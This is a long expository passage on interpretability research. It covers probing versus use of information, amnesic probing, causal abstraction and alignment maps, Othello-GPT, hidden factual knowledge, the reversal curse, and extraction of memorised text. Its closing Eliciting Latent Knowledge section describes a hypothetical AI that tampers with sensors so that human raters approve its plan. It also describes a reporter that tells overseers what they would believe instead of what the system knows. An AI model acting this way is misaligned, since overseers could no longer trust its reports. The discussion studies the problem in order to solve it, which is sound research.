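Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, constructs two systems that store the same bit, but only one uses it. In each round, a hidden bit θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The systems must answer a question x, also 0 or 1. The correct answer is x if θ is 0 and the opposite of x if θ is 1.

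Both systems receive one solved example before answering. For instance, if the answer to question 0 is 1, θ must be 1. Each system stores the value of θ in a register p and reports p correctly when asked for the probability that θ is 1. To answer a new question x, system A flips x if p is 1, while system B repeats x regardless of p.

| θ | Register p in both systems | Question x | Correct answer | System A | System B |
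|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

System A is never wrong and system B is wrong half the time, but their registers hold the same V-information about θ. This holds for any family of readers that includes the rule "predict that θ equals p" and the rule that always gives both values a probability of one half. The best such reader needs 1 bit to encode θ without the register and 0 bits with it, so both registers hold 1 bit of V-information about θ, and no probe of them could distinguish the two systems.

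System B uses the bit in its register when it reports a probability, but the bit has no effect on its answers. This supports Harding's decision to treat representation as relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that this makes representation explain too little, because a map of Toronto should help to explain every trip in the city, not only one route. But the information in B serves one purpose and not another, like the memory that lets Jack state Beatrice Ogden's apartment number but not her name.

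A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a system has lost the information. Information is really lost when two histories that require different answers leave the system in exactly the same state. Wu proves that no way of reading that state can then be right more than half the time on an equal mixture of the two. System B's errors have a different cause, and changing its answering rule would correct them without any new information.

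### Removing a property

One way to test for use is to delete the information and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2021 under the name *amnesic probing*. Suppose a linear probe distinguishes nouns from verbs along a direction w of length 1. The researcher removes that direction from an activation vector h:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). Since h′ has no component along w, the probe can no longer use that direction. Other directions may still separate nouns from verbs, so the researcher trains another linear probe and removes its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The rest of the network then runs on the altered vector. Because any deletion can do damage, the researcher also does a control run with the same number of random directions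 removed.

Elazar and colleagues removed individual properties from BERT's representations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict the size of this effect. This was early evidence that a property can be easy to extract yet matter little to the network's task.

Removing every linear trace of a property may leave nonlinear traces that later layers can use, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the network ignores the property. If behaviour does get worse, the cause could be the loss of other information that the deleted directions carried. Harding's test of use therefore requires the intervention to change nothing else in the activation vector.

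Deletion also allows only a rather vague prediction, that performance will get worse. Yetman requires behaviour to change in a way that fits the supposed content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) applies a similar condition to beliefs. If a model's answers get worse as the supposed belief becomes less accurate, the paper counts that as evidence that the model uses the belief. A researcher who inserts a specific wrong value can predict which wrong answer the model will give.

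### Swapping a value between two inputs

*Causal abstraction* extends Davies's common-cause test from a single rule to a whole algorithm. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Researchers test for this with *interchange interventions*, in which they take the activations that supposedly encode a value in one run of the network and put them into another run.

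Geiger and colleagues studied a task with four objects, each a short list of numbers. The correct answer is "true" if both the first pair and the second pair match or if neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. The researcher's hypothesis is that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With letters for the objects, one test goes as follows:

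1. Run the network on a base input, A A B C. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, D E F F. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false".
3. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base input if its result for the first pair came from the source. Now neither pair matches, so it should output "true".
4. Run the network on the base input again. At the chosen layer, replace the activations that supposedly encode the result for the first pair with those from the source run, and let the later layers continue as usual.
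5. Check whether the network outputs "true".

Each input produces "false" on its own. If the swap produces "true", the new activations have changed the output without simply carrying over the source's answer. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

A network may spread one value over many activations, in which case no single group of them can be swapped. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back:

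h_new = φ⁻¹(chosen coordinates of φ(h_source), remaining coordinates of φ(h_base))

Geiger and colleagues used linear alignment maps, trained to make the network's outputs match the predictions as often as possible. So an alignment map is another fitted reader, like a probe, except that it also determines what the later layers receive.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, without any description of the rules or the board. Yetman reports that 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. After Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. Memorised sequences can't easily explain this. But Yetman warns against inferring a representation from behaviour alone. In Yetman's example, a driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point may have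 a map, or she may have tried every street or turned right at each corner.

Linear probes could not read the board in terms of "black" and "white" discs, but could once Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Li and colleagues had already read the original labels using a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, with an error rate of 1.7% at the network's best layer.

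Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. The later layers computed the next move from the altered activations, and the researchers compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they compared the unaltered network's moves with the same board. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar control by adding or subtracting a vector for "mine" or "yours" at a given square.

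The two sets of labels describe the same boards, but a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour by combining its owner with whose turn it is. If the researcher trains the probe only on positions where black is about to move, "mine" always means "black", and the probe can read the colour. So the first probes failed because of the combination of a linear probe, colour labels and positions from both players' turns.

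*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, or what the direction stands for. In Othello-GPT, whether a direction stands for "black" or "mine" is a question about content. A single intervention can't distinguish the two, because turning a black disc white on black's move also turns it from "mine" to "yours". The evidence comes from comparing moves by different players. If adding the same vector makes the later layers treat a disc as black on black's move and as white on white's move, they are treating it as "mine" both times. The researcher's concepts determine which probes succeed, but not how the network's moves change when someone adds that vector.

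### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Li and colleagues relied on a nonlinear probe to decide how to change the activations. If an alignment map can be nonlinear too, it may do so much of the work that a successful swap says little about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

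- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some activations would make the rest of the network output any given answer.
- The network has enough layers and activations to give each step of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

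These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models whose last layer is too narrow to make every word in the vocabulary the top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice.

The four objects from the interchange test show why the proof works. The inputs are countable, so a map can number them and write each input's number into every coordinate. Suppose there are two coordinates, the base input A A B C is number 3, and the source input D E F F is number 8. The base then becomes (3, 3) and the source (8, 8). The first coordinate is supposed to encode whether the first pair matches. It does, because the number identifies the entire input, but it also encodes everything else about the input.

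Swapping the first coordinate gives (8, 3). No ordinary run of the network produces this combination, so whoever constructs the map can choose which activations it stands for. The numbers 8 and 3 identify both inputs and therefore determine the algorithm's answer, "true". By the third assumption, some activations make the later layers output "true", so the map converts (8, 3) into one such set of activations. The same method works for every other swap. There are always enough suitable activations, because an output that clearly favors one answer still favors it after small changes to the activations. Each answer therefore has uncountably many activation vectors, while there are only countably many swaps. The proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

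The network contributes only distinct representations of its inputs and the ability to output each answer. The map already contains the algorithm's answers, much as a large probe memorises the random tags in a control task.

The theorem establishes only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds of map: one that left the activations unchanged, a linear one, and a reversible neural network. On the task with four objects, linear maps were less accurate in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the results of the two comparisons are easiest to find early on. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so the apparent location of the results depended on the map. The most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

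They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks the person who is not the giver. Models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned this task. Nonlinear maps still aligned them with the algorithm, and they aligned models of every size perfectly when the models' weights were random.

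The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these results. An untrained network that gives wrong answers can still match the algorithm every time because the score only counts runs with a swap. If a researcher replaces a value with itself, the conversion back restores the original activations, φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h, and the network makes its usual mistake. The map can correct the answer only when a swap creates a new combination of values. The formal definition of causal abstraction also requires matching answers when nobody intervenes, so these untrained networks don't satisfy it despite their perfect scores. Checking ordinary performance first would exclude them, but it wouldn't exclude a network that solves the task by some other algorithm.

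In practice, flexible maps did not fit every proposed algorithm. One algorithm for the four objects copies the first object and uses the copy to compute the answer, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small, because further tests suggested that the activations do encode the first object.

### Limits on the map

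The construction in the proof doesn't work if only linear maps are allowed. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. A researcher who wants to know what the model has learned would prefer the linear result, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this preference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on its own, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

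Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks encode information linearly. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. Some of them count a circle as linear in a broader sense, because it lies within a flat two-dimensional part of the activations, but the limit would then need a more careful definition. The symmetry argument of Lee and Kondor (2026) would allow probes that multiply activations, but it doesn't directly settle which alignment maps to allow, since those must also be reversible.

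Linear swaps can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping part of a network's activations can alter its behaviour through a parallel pathway rather than through the feature under study. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

Another response is to require that a map work on inputs it wasn't trained on. The map in the proof needs complete information about every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. But the maps did generalise to new examples that resembled the training data, including in networks with random weights. Ordinary test examples are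 therefore not enough, and a researcher must decide how different the new inputs should be. Yetman's requirement of robust behaviour involves a similar decision, because what counts as robust depends on the task and the environment.

Researchers can also penalize a map for its complexity, as Voita and Titov did for probes. In the same Pythia model, maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, while the eight-layer map worked from the start. Training reduced how much the map had to add, which the eight-layer map's accuracy alone would not show. But nobody has found a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise making some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

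The vectors that Nanda and colleagues found in Othello-GPT do better on all these counts than a flexible map fitted to a random network. Adding a vector is about as simple as an intervention can be, and the same vector for a square works in many games. Adding it also changes the moves of a network that played legally before the intervention.

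## Do language models hold facts that they do not state?

A language model could encode a fact that never shows in any of its answers, unlike Othello-GPT, which uses the board it encodes every time it picks a move. Someone who reads only the answers could not tell whether the model lacks the fact or encodes it without stating it. Researchers have tried to separate the two cases by training probes, varying the questions, and asking the same question many times.

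### Scoring every candidate answer

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. The model may have guessed, or it may have given a wrong answer that was only slightly more probable than the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore judge a scoring method S by the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers that it ranks in the right order. They call this share K:

K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

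Here q is the question, a is a correct answer, ã is a wrong one, and Ω is the set of all pairs (a, ã). The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. If K is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge.

External scoring methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens. The study tested three such scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked to check it. Internal methods may also use the model's activations. The study's internal method was a linear probe that estimates the chance that a candidate answer is correct.

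Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models, had to name the maker of the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
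| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it is not more likely to generate "Volvo Buses" than any of them. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, although it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct. That low score doesn't affect K, which measures the order of the scores, but a person who showed the probe only "Volvo" would probably conclude that the answer was wrong.

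The questions covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they are hard to guess and have one clear answer. To the 1,000 samples for each question, they added the model's most likely answer. If the correct answer was still missing, as it was for 64% of the questions, they added it from a database. A separate language model labelled the candidate answers, and the researchers checked its labels by hand and found that more than 99% were accurate.

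The probe had a higher K than any external method for all three models and all four relations. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external method (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%). The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, and it worked particularly well for Llama. Someone who can already suggest the answer can therefore extract much of what a model fails to produce.

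On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% if that answer must also have had a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain these cases. The spouse questions, for example, had more than 200 different candidates each on average, so random scores would rank the right one first less than once in 200 questions.

### What might the probe have added?

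A probe can learn facts from its own training data, as the dispute over probing showed, so Gekhman and colleagues kept test questions out of the training set. For marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa, because knowing one person's spouse also answers the question about that spouse. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference to the probe's performance, which suggests that it learned a general sign of correctness rather than a list of facts.

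They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and took the wrong answers from the model's own samples. If the wrong answers were made up, the probe might only learn how much probability the model gives an answer. If the training set mixed questions the model can answer with questions it can't, the probe might learn to recognise the ones it can answer, which doesn't help to rank several answers to the same question. They argued for these choices but did not test what happens without them.

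The precautions don't exclude every shortcut. For instance, a probe could learn that spouses tend to have names from the same country, and favour a Norwegian name for the spouse of a Norwegian author. A scorer that sees only the text of the question and answer, like the baseline Garg proposes for other probes, would show how well such hints alone predict the correct answer.

The comparison with generation probabilities is also uneven. The wrong candidates were sampled from the model, while many correct ones are on the list only because the researchers added them, so those are bound to have low probabilities. Asking the model to check an answer avoids most of this problem, and the reported gaps use that method as the baseline. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, and the external methods had no training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge also requires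 an internal method to beat every possible external one. They tried three external methods, so a better prompt might close part of the gap.

A high K also improves accuracy less than one might expect. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%. The probe can evidently rank answers better without often changing which one comes first.

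### Telling storage from recall by behaviour

Outsiders cannot train a probe on a commercial model whose activations are secret. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use questions instead. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first concert (the Boardwalk club), with eight attempts at each question.

They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. In one test, the model sees the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears and has to continue. In another, the same passage ends with a question. Success in more than half of the gradable attempts at either test is enough. They count a fact as known only if the model also answers four questions without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played, in different words, and two ask which band first played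 at the Boardwalk. The model takes the encoding tests without thinking, meaning without writing out intermediate reasoning, but takes the knowledge tests both with and without it. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
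| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. In the smaller Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, but the larger models failed to recall many of the newly encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is the main obstacle for the strongest models.

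In this report's terms, their "encoded" means extractable by a reader who supplies the original passage. A model that fails that test may still hold the fact in its weights. The two standards also differ in strictness, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each test with probability 0.9, independently of the others and regardless of the setting. It passes at least one of two tests in 1 − 0.1² = 99% of cases and all four in 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures are similar to those of the strongest models, even though this hypothetical model is as good at recall as at completion. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the definitions probably account for some of the reported gap.

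The same effect could enlarge the difference between well-known and obscure facts. If a model is slightly less likely to answer each question about an obscure fact correctly, it will fail a four-part test much more often. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited pages, it encoded 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those.

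Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 points for well-known ones. In models designed to think before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that weren't encoded. The models also gave correct answers more consistently, which counts against another explanation that Calderon and colleagues considered, that thinking produces more lucky hits by making answers more varied. Since the questions need no chain of reasoning, they think that writing out related material helps the model recall a fact it already encodes. The results fit this explanation, but facts that pass the encoding test may also be easier to work out.

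### One right answer in fifty

An easier way to test for unstated knowledge is to ask the same question repeatedly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this with codes from medical catalogues. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, for example, ataxia has the code HP:0001251. They count Llama-3.1-8B as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers contains the right code. Chance hits should be rare, because 50 random picks from the ontology's 18,961 entries would include the right one about 0.3% of the time.

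They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of these terms for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. The model's most likely answer was right for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% afterwards. Terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, and the others took 11.4. At any point in training, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a term with latent knowledge as one without it, after adjusting for how often the term and its code occur in medical texts and databases.

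A second experiment gives better evidence that fine-tuning can bring out something already present. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 different terms that it had got wrong before training. It learned 22 of them, mostly terms with latent knowledge, even though their codes were not in the training data. The estimated effect of latent knowledge was large, a factor of 13.7, but uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 42.6. A term counted as learned if the model got it right after any of the 20 epochs, so the model may have later got some of the 22 wrong again.

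Latent knowledge didn't prevent the model from getting facts wrong that it had previously stated correctly. Of 43 such Gene Ontology terms, the model got 24 wrong at some point during fine-tuning, mainly those that weren't in the training data.

Sampling tests also miss many answers. If the right code has a probability of 0.01 per sample, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples, so the test would miss most such terms. It would also miss the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first after 1,000 samples had failed to produce them. But if an answer does appear once in 50 samples, the model has expressed it, so it is not hidden in their sense. "Latent" here means only that the model doesn't give the answer as its first choice.

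### How a fact ends up out of reach

The training objective can explain why models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-order biographies held facts that no question retrieved. When such a model predicts a person's employer, it can use the birth date and university, which came earlier, as well as the name, so training doesn't reward it for linking the employer to the name alone. When the sentence order varies, the name is the only clue that is always available.

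Real facts usually appear in many wordings. That may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests, whereas the models in the biography experiments failed completely without varied text. Obscure facts probably appear in fewer wordings, which would fit their lower recall. However, the number of visits to a page is only a rough guide to how many ways people have written about its subject.

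Models trained on "A is B" can still fail to answer questions that start from B. Berglund and colleagues called this the "reversal curse", and Allen-Zhu and Li also found it with their biographies. A fair test needs a reversal that follows from the original, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) requires a proper inverse relation. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies "Bob's wife is Alice", but "Paris is a city" doesn't make "Paris" the correct response to "city".

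According to *DiffER* (2026), the usual explanation is that the MLP layers of a transformer work as look-up tables that lead from a key to a value but not back. A table with a single entry shows what this means for different readers. Let the key be k = (1, 0), which stands for Oasis, and the value v = (0, 1), which stands for the Boardwalk. The matrix that stores the link is

W = v kᵀ = [0 0; 1 0]

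with the semicolon separating its two rows. When Oasis goes in, the layer computes Wk = (0, 1), which is the Boardwalk. When the Boardwalk goes in, it computes Wv = (0, 0), which is nothing. But someone who has the weights can swap the rows and columns and compute Wᵀv = (1, 0), which is Oasis. The matrix encodes the link fully, and an outsider can extract it in both directions. The network can use it in only one, because it never computes Wᵀ. Real layers store many overlapping entries, so reading them backwards would be much harder.

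Later results show that the failure is partial and avoidable. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reverse ones, and thinking reduced the difference from about 9 percentage points to 2. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a model with 1 billion weights and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the failure with such data. These results show that a model can learn to reverse facts, but not that the original model already held them in a reversible form.

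Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that models do hold the association in both directions. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. But a model that stored the association in only one direction would produce the same result. Someone with a phone number and four possible names can look up each name in a telephone book and see which number matches. Similarly, a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned. Thinking may work in a similar way, if the model first lists some bands and then recalls where each started. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the fact is extractable when the options are given, but not that the model holds the association in both directions.

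### Text that comes out word for word

For memorised passages, researchers have a formal definition of "extractable" that includes the number of attempts a user makes. The older test was to give the model the beginning of a training text, let it choose the most probable token at every step, and check whether the continuation matched. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that users can try more than once and that models usually choose tokens partly at random. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a user who supplies its beginning and samples n times gets the exact continuation at least once with probability p or more.

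Let p_z be the probability of the exact continuation in one attempt. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the condition is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For p_z = 0.01 and p = 0.9, this is log 0.1 / log 0.99 ≈ 229.1, so the user needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance. An even chance takes 69 attempts, and a 99.9% chance takes 688. If a user wants a 90% chance, the passage is extractable with 230 attempts but not with only 100. Whether an answer is "never" seen also depends on the number of samples. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, so some of the answers that Gekhman and colleagues never saw might appear in 10,000.

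The old test can fail because of one token. In an example from the Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The next correct token was the second most probable, so the old test went wrong from there. Random sampling had a 16.2% probability of producing the whole passage, so by the formula, 14 attempts are needed for a 90% chance of producing it at least once.

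Hayes and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 emails from the company Enron from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, which had been trained on all of them. The old test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while sampling with enough attempts extracted 9.04%. But a user who wanted 99.9% certainty needed more than 169 attempts per email to match the old test. Pythia with 1 billion weights appeared to have memorised more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo when measured by the old test, but less when measured by sampling.

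With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails that were not in the training data. When they required only a 10% chance of success, the extraction rate stayed at effectively 0% until the number of attempts passed 50,000.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability of the exact next 50. This probability is normally tiny. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. They also tested a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from its copyright notice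 and popular quotes, every passage had a probability less than a trillionth of that threshold.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The extractable share of the first Harry Potter book depends on how reliable the extraction has to be. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the book, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued the model's developer, the share was below 0.4% at either threshold.

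What the reader already has can matter as much as the number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens, but the longer prompts required having much more of the text already. For passages with low probabilities, a reader would also have to recognise the right continuation among hundreds of wrong ones, which is easy for a credit card number that can be checked but hard for a page of an unfamiliar novel.

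The attempt counts also assume random sampling. Cooper and colleagues note that a search for the most probable sequence can sometimes produce in one attempt a passage that sampling would produce once in a thousand attempts. With such a search, Llama 3.1 generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. Commercial models can hold long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that the longest nearly exact passage from the same book was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 for GPT-4.1.

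Cooper and colleagues distinguish extraction, which reproduces training text in a model's output, from memorisation, which covers training text that someone could reconstruct from the model by any means. A model's weights may therefore contain a passage that no prompt brings out. Someone who can alter the weights may also be able to recover information that developers believe they have removed.

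## Can people elicit an answer that they cannot check?

Researchers can confirm that they have extracted a page of *1984* from a language model by comparing it with the book. Gekhman and colleagues could test their probe against a database of correct answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how people could extract information that an AI system has worked out about the world when they can't observe the facts themselves and so have nothing to compare it with.

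### Two reporters for one diamond

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's view of the room and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out that plan. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they rate the predicted videos instead, and the system chooses plans whose videos get high ratings. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can also get a high rating.

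Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must encode the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. They want to add a reporter, a further part of the network that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases that they fully understand, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But this training could produce either of two reporters:

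- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor encodes about the room and puts it in human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches these for the diamond and reports "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country".
- The *human simulator* takes the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

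| Situation | What the predictor encodes | What a person concludes | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond present | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief covers the lens clumsily | Diamond gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief tampers with the camera and leaves no visible trace | Diamond gone | Present | Gone | Present |

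The translator and the simulator give different answers only when there is tampering that people can't see. People can't include correctly labeled examples of this tampering in the training data, because they don't know when it has happened. On all other cases, the two reporters have the same training loss. Human mistakes can give the simulator a lower loss than the translator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the translator matches 990 labels, while the simulator can match all 1,000.

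Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would favour the translator. Someone could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then supply the true label, which a simulator of an ordinary observer would get wrong. But a reporter could simulate a better observer, who checks for every trick that a person might devise. That reporter would still miss an attack based on facts that people don't know, such as an obscure way to corrupt a computer's memory. AI assistants could teach people more of these facts. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it, so the predictor could still use facts that people haven't learned.

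### Concepts that do not match

The translator also needs a human concept to translate into. People think of a vault as containing solid objects, but a predictor might represent it as atoms, or as quantities that nobody has named. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the two sets of concepts *ontology identification*. If no single variable in the predictor represents the diamond, someone who can read every activation still doesn't know which combination of them means that the diamond is in the room.

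Such a mismatch can also make the simpler reporter the wrong one to choose. A simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a definition of each concept it reports. But the translator's size grows as the predictor's concepts become less like people's, while the simulator's size stays the same. Suppose a simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. A translator that counts the people in a room might take 1 million bits if the predictor encodes solid objects, and 50 million if it encodes physical fields. A penalty on length would then favour the translator for the first predictor and the simulator for the second.

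Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computing time, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They also consider penalising reporters that depend on the finished video, which a simulator seems to need but a translator doesn't. But if a thief disables the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, the predictor may compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he takes it. A reporter trained to finish early could stop there and answer "safe".

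"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a training strategy if there is one coherent case in which it would fail, however unlikely that case is. Its arguments therefore show that the strategies it considers are not guaranteed to work, but they do not show that ordinary training would probably produce a simulator.

### Honest answers and rewarded answers

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the reward it receives in training. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent observes that fact before it decides. Developers can't base a reward directly on a fact that is latent for them, so the diagram has no arrow from such a fact to the reward.

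An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o)

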